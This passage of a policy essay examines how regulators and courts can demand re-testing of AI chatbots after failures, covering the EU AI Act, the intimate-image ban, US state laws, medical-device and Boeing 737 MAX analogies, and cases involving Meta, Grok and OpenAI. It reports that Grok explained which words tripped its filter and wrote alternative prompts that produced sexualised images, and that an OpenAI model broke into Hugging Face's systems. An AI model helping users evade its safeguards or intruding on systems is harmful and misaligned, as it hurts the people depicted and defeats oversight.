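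The girl's family should also get the result. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, a company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators would see the full audit report, while the family would get only a standard summary, like any other member of the public. The researcher should tell the family what she found before she publishes it, in plain language, including which conditions she could not reproduce. She can offer them the test transcripts, with a warning about what is in them, but should not publish anything that would identify the girl. If the chatbot passes now and fails again after an update, the family should hear about it from the researcher or the company before they read it in the news.

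## What can regulators and courts demand after a failure?

Regulators and courts can make a company act on a failed re-test, while the researcher in the invented case can only publish it. Depending on the law, a company may have to report an incident, correct whatever caused it, or prove that the correction worked. Most rules on AI require only reporting and correction. The EU has come closest to requiring proof, in a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

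### Reporting and correcting under the EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, to investigate any serious incident. The provider must also report the incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Until it has informed them, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would help a tester because it gives the provider a legal reason to preserve the faulty version.

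Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The article doesn't require anyone to recreate the failure afterwards. If the fix amounts to a "substantial modification", the provider must repeat the assessment it made before putting the system on the market, which includes testing against thresholds chosen in advance. But the provider could pass that assessment without rerunning the case that caused the harm.

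These duties do not apply yet. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products. Even then, a general chatbot that a teenager uses for company is unlikely to count as high-risk.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, have wider powers. They can order a provider to correct an AI system that endangers people, and can restrict or withdraw the system if the provider doesn't comply. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) notes that only eight member states had appointed these authorities by June.

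Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including reporting serious incidents. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines for those reports and commits them to revise their risk assessment when an incident undermines it. A developer might try to reproduce the failure as part of that revision, but the code focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

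### The ban on intimate images

The new ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies to systems intended for making child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also applies to an ordinary image generator if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

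According to the regulation's introductory notes, called recitals, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create duties of their own. The ban doesn't order a re-test, but a company that has received a report of misuse will struggle to demonstrate that its fix works without running the reported prompts again.

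The main uncertainty is what "reproducible" means, because the recitals give no number of attempts. A tester who gets a forbidden image in five of ten attempts has clearly reproduced the failure. One such image in 500 attempts is harder to judge, and an authority could decide the case only if the tester reported the failure rate and the exact conditions. The ban also covers only output that a user can get without "significant technical modification". It would therefore cover output obtained by rewording a refused request, but presumably not output obtained by retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals.

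The ban does not cover realistic images that show no intimate parts, though such images were part of the scandal that led to it. A tester who repeated Wired's January count of Grok's pictures of women in swimsuits or states of undress would therefore include many that the ban permits. Red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, is allowed for child abuse material only where national law provides a defence, so a charity in a country without such a defence still can't run the test.

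A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms. The European Commission supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok in X. Its assessment is meant to start from the risk reports that platforms already produce under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X's reports are a poor starting point. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

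### American state laws

California passed two relevant laws in 2025. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured users sue. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. As passed, neither law requires a developer to show that it has fixed a known failure. More chatbot laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG on AI selling user conversations* (2026).

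State officials have asked for more than these two laws require. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to demand safety testing and recall procedures. They gave the companies until 16 January to commit to changes. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) describes the demands. A letter can't compel a company to act, but it puts the company on notice before any lawsuit.

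### Medical devices and the Boeing 737 MAX

Companies that sell medical devices in the United States must check their fixes. Until February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) quality rules required manufacturers to verify or validate that a corrective action worked and did not adversely affect the device. The FDA has since adopted an international standard, ISO 13485, under which manufacturers must still review whether a correction worked and verify that it has not made the device less safe.

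If the alarm on an insulin pump sometimes fails to sound, the manufacturer has to do more than send out new software before it can close the case. It has to gather evidence that the alarm now works and keep that evidence for FDA inspectors. It also has to check that the new software doesn't make the alarm sound all night, which would lead patients to switch it off. A chatbot company would meet the same standard by testing both dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The manufacturer does most of this checking itself, so oversight depends on inspectors who can demand its records.

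Aviation regulators went further after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused a flight control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add pilot instructions to the flight manual and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which was still unfinished when the second crash happened.

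Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. In the summer of 2020, FAA pilots flew the modified aircraft for three days and deliberately triggered MCAS. The FAA lifted the American grounding that November, after 20 months, and its directive required a test flight of each stored aircraft before it carried passengers again.

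The FAA could insist on this because no airliner may carry passengers without its approval, and it employs its own test pilots. The flight recorders had preserved the conditions of the failure, and investigators had identified a cause that a pilot could reproduce on demand. Boeing couldn't secretly change the design during the tests, and most passengers could fly on other aircraft in the meantime.

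Medical-device rules are a better template than aircraft groundings for most chatbot failures. A chatbot usually needs no approval, the company holds the records, and the failure may occur in one conversation out of a thousand for reasons nobody fully understands. The developer might also replace the model several times in 20 months, so a test that took that long would approve a model no longer in use. A grounding makes more sense for a separate function, such as editing photographs of real people, that the company can switch off without shutting down the rest of the product.

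### Orders and commitments that include a check

US regulators once required a company to test an AI system before using it again. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. If it later used such a system, it would have to test it for errors and shut it down if it couldn't control the risks. Rite Aid went out of business in 2025, before the ban ended, so nobody will find out how well the arrangement would have worked.

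The New Mexico order against Meta is broader but vaguer about proof. On 6 August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the community as a whole. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million and to introduce protections under a five-year decree. Meta must prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its AI chatbots, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026).

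The court will supervise the changes. Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) reports that Brooke Istook of the advocacy group Heat Initiative welcomed the prospect of an official "checking the homework of these companies". But Meta has no deadline for introducing the protections, and the reported terms include no failure rate or test that would show whether the chatbots comply. Meta said it would appeal, and the state's attorney general acknowledged that this could take months or years, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

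If Meta does introduce the protections, the order will make a good re-test possible because it applies only in New Mexico. A tester could set up matching accounts posing as 14-year-olds in New Mexico and neighbouring Arizona, and hold the same conversations in both states. If the chatbots flirted in 20% of runs in Arizona and 2% in New Mexico, the order would probably be the reason for the difference. If the rates were equally low, Meta might have changed its chatbots everywhere. The tester would have to be in each state, or appear to Meta to be there, because an account placed in the wrong state would get the wrong protections.

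The EU has demanded an independent check of a fix at X, though the fix does not concern Grok's images. The Commission fined X in December 2025 for transparency failures, and in July 2026 it accepted the company's plan to improve its public database of advertisements and researchers' access to data. An outside auditor must assess the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations in full, according to *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* (The Brussels Times). *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* (Pala, 2026) reports that X has six months to make the changes and another six to submit the audit. The audit could arrive 19 months after the fine. The plan also gives approved researchers free access to X's public data, which they could use to count the images that Grok posts.

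#### Ofcom, X and Grok

The British regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X over Grok's images in January 2026. If it finds a breach, it can order X to take specific steps and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have the site blocked (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). By its October update, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation of Grok had also produced no outcome by 3 December.

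Ofcom has obtained some changes without a ruling. Its investigators found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes still open pornography on X, and X then restricted that content. Grok's developer also blocked the separate Grok app from making images of real people in revealing clothes, even though Ofcom had no power to investigate how that app creates images. Ofcom says it will monitor these restrictions but has not published any failure rates for them.

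X agreed to review posts reported as illegal hate or terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours (Ofcom, 2026). It will send Ofcom figures every quarter for a year, and Ofcom will cross-check them against its own tests. X met both targets in the first quarter, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively it takes illegal posts down. The targets measure only how quickly X reviews a report, and X could meet them while leaving the post up, so a regulator that wants proof of a fix should set the target for the harm itself.

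### The lawsuits of November 2026

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which owns X and Grok's developer, on 23 November 2026. They accuse it of misleading consumers about Grok's safety while allowing it to produce sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent. Virginia wants a court order against further violations, refunds for consumers, the surrender of profits, and up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). Oregon also wants civil penalties and a court order, according to IBTimes UK's *Oregon and Virginia Sue Elon Musk's SpaceX Under Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Both cases have just begun, and the Virginia court had not scheduled a hearing when the suit was reported.

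Shortly before Virginia sued, its investigators ran a small re-test using a test account and found that Grok still turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images without asking about consent. When Grok refused a request, it explained which words had triggered the filter and wrote other prompts, which worked. This suggests that the filter screened for certain words, while the model behind it could still produce the harmful images and would help users get round the filter. The reported findings do not include the number of attempts, so they do not show how common the failure was.

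The investigators' result matters because the suits rest on consumer protection law. A company that tells the public it has fixed a fault may be breaking the law if it hasn't, so a failed re-test can be evidence of deception as well as of harm. In January, Elon Musk wrote that when a hacked prompt makes Grok do something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". The company also told Scripps News that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok (*Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*).

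Oregon had sued OpenAI six days earlier over ChatGPT's effects on children. KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state wants at least $2.035 billion in damages and argues that users can easily get round the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens. The state is also asking the court to order protections "that actually work", according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026). If the court agrees, somebody will have to decide what "work" means, and a useful order would name the harms, the kinds of account, the acceptance threshold, the tester and the date.

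### Who has to prove that the fix works?

In an American court, the state generally has to prove that the company broke the law. A federal regulator that doubts a recall, such as Waymo's, also has to build its own case. But when the FAA grounded Boeing's aircraft, Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe, and it lost money every day until it did.

It seems fair to divide the burden of proof. Whoever makes the accusation should first show that the product caused the harm. If the company then claims to have fixed the product, it should have to support that claim, because it has the faulty version and the logs. The regulator, as an outsider, could choose the test cases and set the acceptance threshold.

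This arrangement fails if the records disappear. The chatbot company Character.AI, which is in bankruptcy, planned to auction its platform on 1 December 2026, along with the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts. Oregon and dozens of other states objected that the buyer would have no duty to protect users, and that the company had given bidders information about its safety failures that it had not given the court. A court could require a buyer to take over any duty to re-test, and could have the records of known failures kept by someone who has no plans to exploit them.

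### Should the product stay in use meanwhile?

Whether a product should stay available during a re-test depends on how severe and reversible the harm is, and on what users would lose without it. Suppose 50,000 distressed teenagers use a chatbot each week and 1% of them get a dangerous answer. Over a three-week re-test, that would be 1,500 dangerous answers. An emergency filter that stopped 90% of them would cut the number to 150 without shutting out the other teenagers, some of whom the chatbot may be helping. If the company can't quickly make the product reasonably safe, it should suspend the function or block the affected users.

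Governments can suspend a system after a failure, as Malaysia and Indonesia did when they temporarily banned Grok in January 2026. X at first only limited image editing to paying subscribers. Virginia's complaint alleges that X's revenue from in-app purchases on mobile then rose by 18% in a day, while the separate Grok app remained free to use. A restriction like this doesn't punish the company and may let it profit from the scandal. A proper suspension would cover every way of reaching the harmful function.

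However, a regulator should not make a company wait for a re-test before releasing an emergency fix. The untested fix may be poor, but the current version is already hurting people. The company should release the fix and keep any temporary restriction in place until the fix passes the re-test.

### What should follow a failed re-test?

| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Severe harm continues at about the old rate | Suspend the function until a later version passes |
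| The rate has fallen but is still above the threshold | Keep the restriction, set a deadline and test again with new cases |
| The harm has stopped, but the product now refuses ordinary requests | Require a better fix without suspending the product |
| The company won't supply the old version or its logs | Keep the restriction, and don't treat the missing evidence as a pass |
| Repeated fixes fail and the harm is grave | Withdraw the function |
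| The company announced a fix that it knew had failed | Impose a penalty |

In every case, the company should tell users what failed and what it has restricted, in the product as well as in a press release. Parents who rely on an alert need to know if it doesn't work.

Fines have to be large enough to matter. Meta's two New Mexico penalties total $942 million, against a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to CityNews' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook’s Meta to pay $567M* (2026). That is less than six days' profit. Virginia's penalty is $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one wilful violation for each of the roughly 6.4 million X accounts in the state, the total would be $16 billion, though a court may well count far fewer.

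Heavy penalties can also discourage companies from looking for failures, because a bad internal result may be used as evidence against them. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating a company that finds and reports a failed fix more leniently than one that hides it. They should not be more lenient about the harm itself, because the people affected would then get less redress when a company was honest.

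### The companies' objections

Before the New Mexico ruling, Meta warned that the state's demands were so burdensome that it might have to withdraw its apps there. The state's attorney general called this a publicity stunt, and the judge made clear that he was not trying to close the apps, according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*. Meta may have exaggerated, but the worry is reasonable. No test can prove that a chatbot could never give a dangerous answer, so if a regulator demanded that proof, users who benefit from the product would lose it. The regulator should set an acceptance threshold instead.

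Companies also object to being singled out. California sued OpenAI in November after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. The New Mexico judge accepted a version of this argument when he declined to make Meta alone verify children's ages. It is a good argument against imposing a rule on one company when its rivals need it too, but a much weaker one against a re-test, which a company owes because its own product has already harmed someone.

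Cost is a more serious problem for small companies. OpenAI or Meta can afford several thousand test conversations and an outside expert to score them, but a start-up with ten employees may not be able to. Regulators could let a small company run fewer tests if it has few users or switches the dangerous function off. They could also maintain shared test accounts and simulated users, so that each company doesn't have to build its own. But if a small company's chatbot has encouraged a child to kill herself, and the company can't afford to find out whether it would do so again, the company should not be allowed to keep offering it to children.
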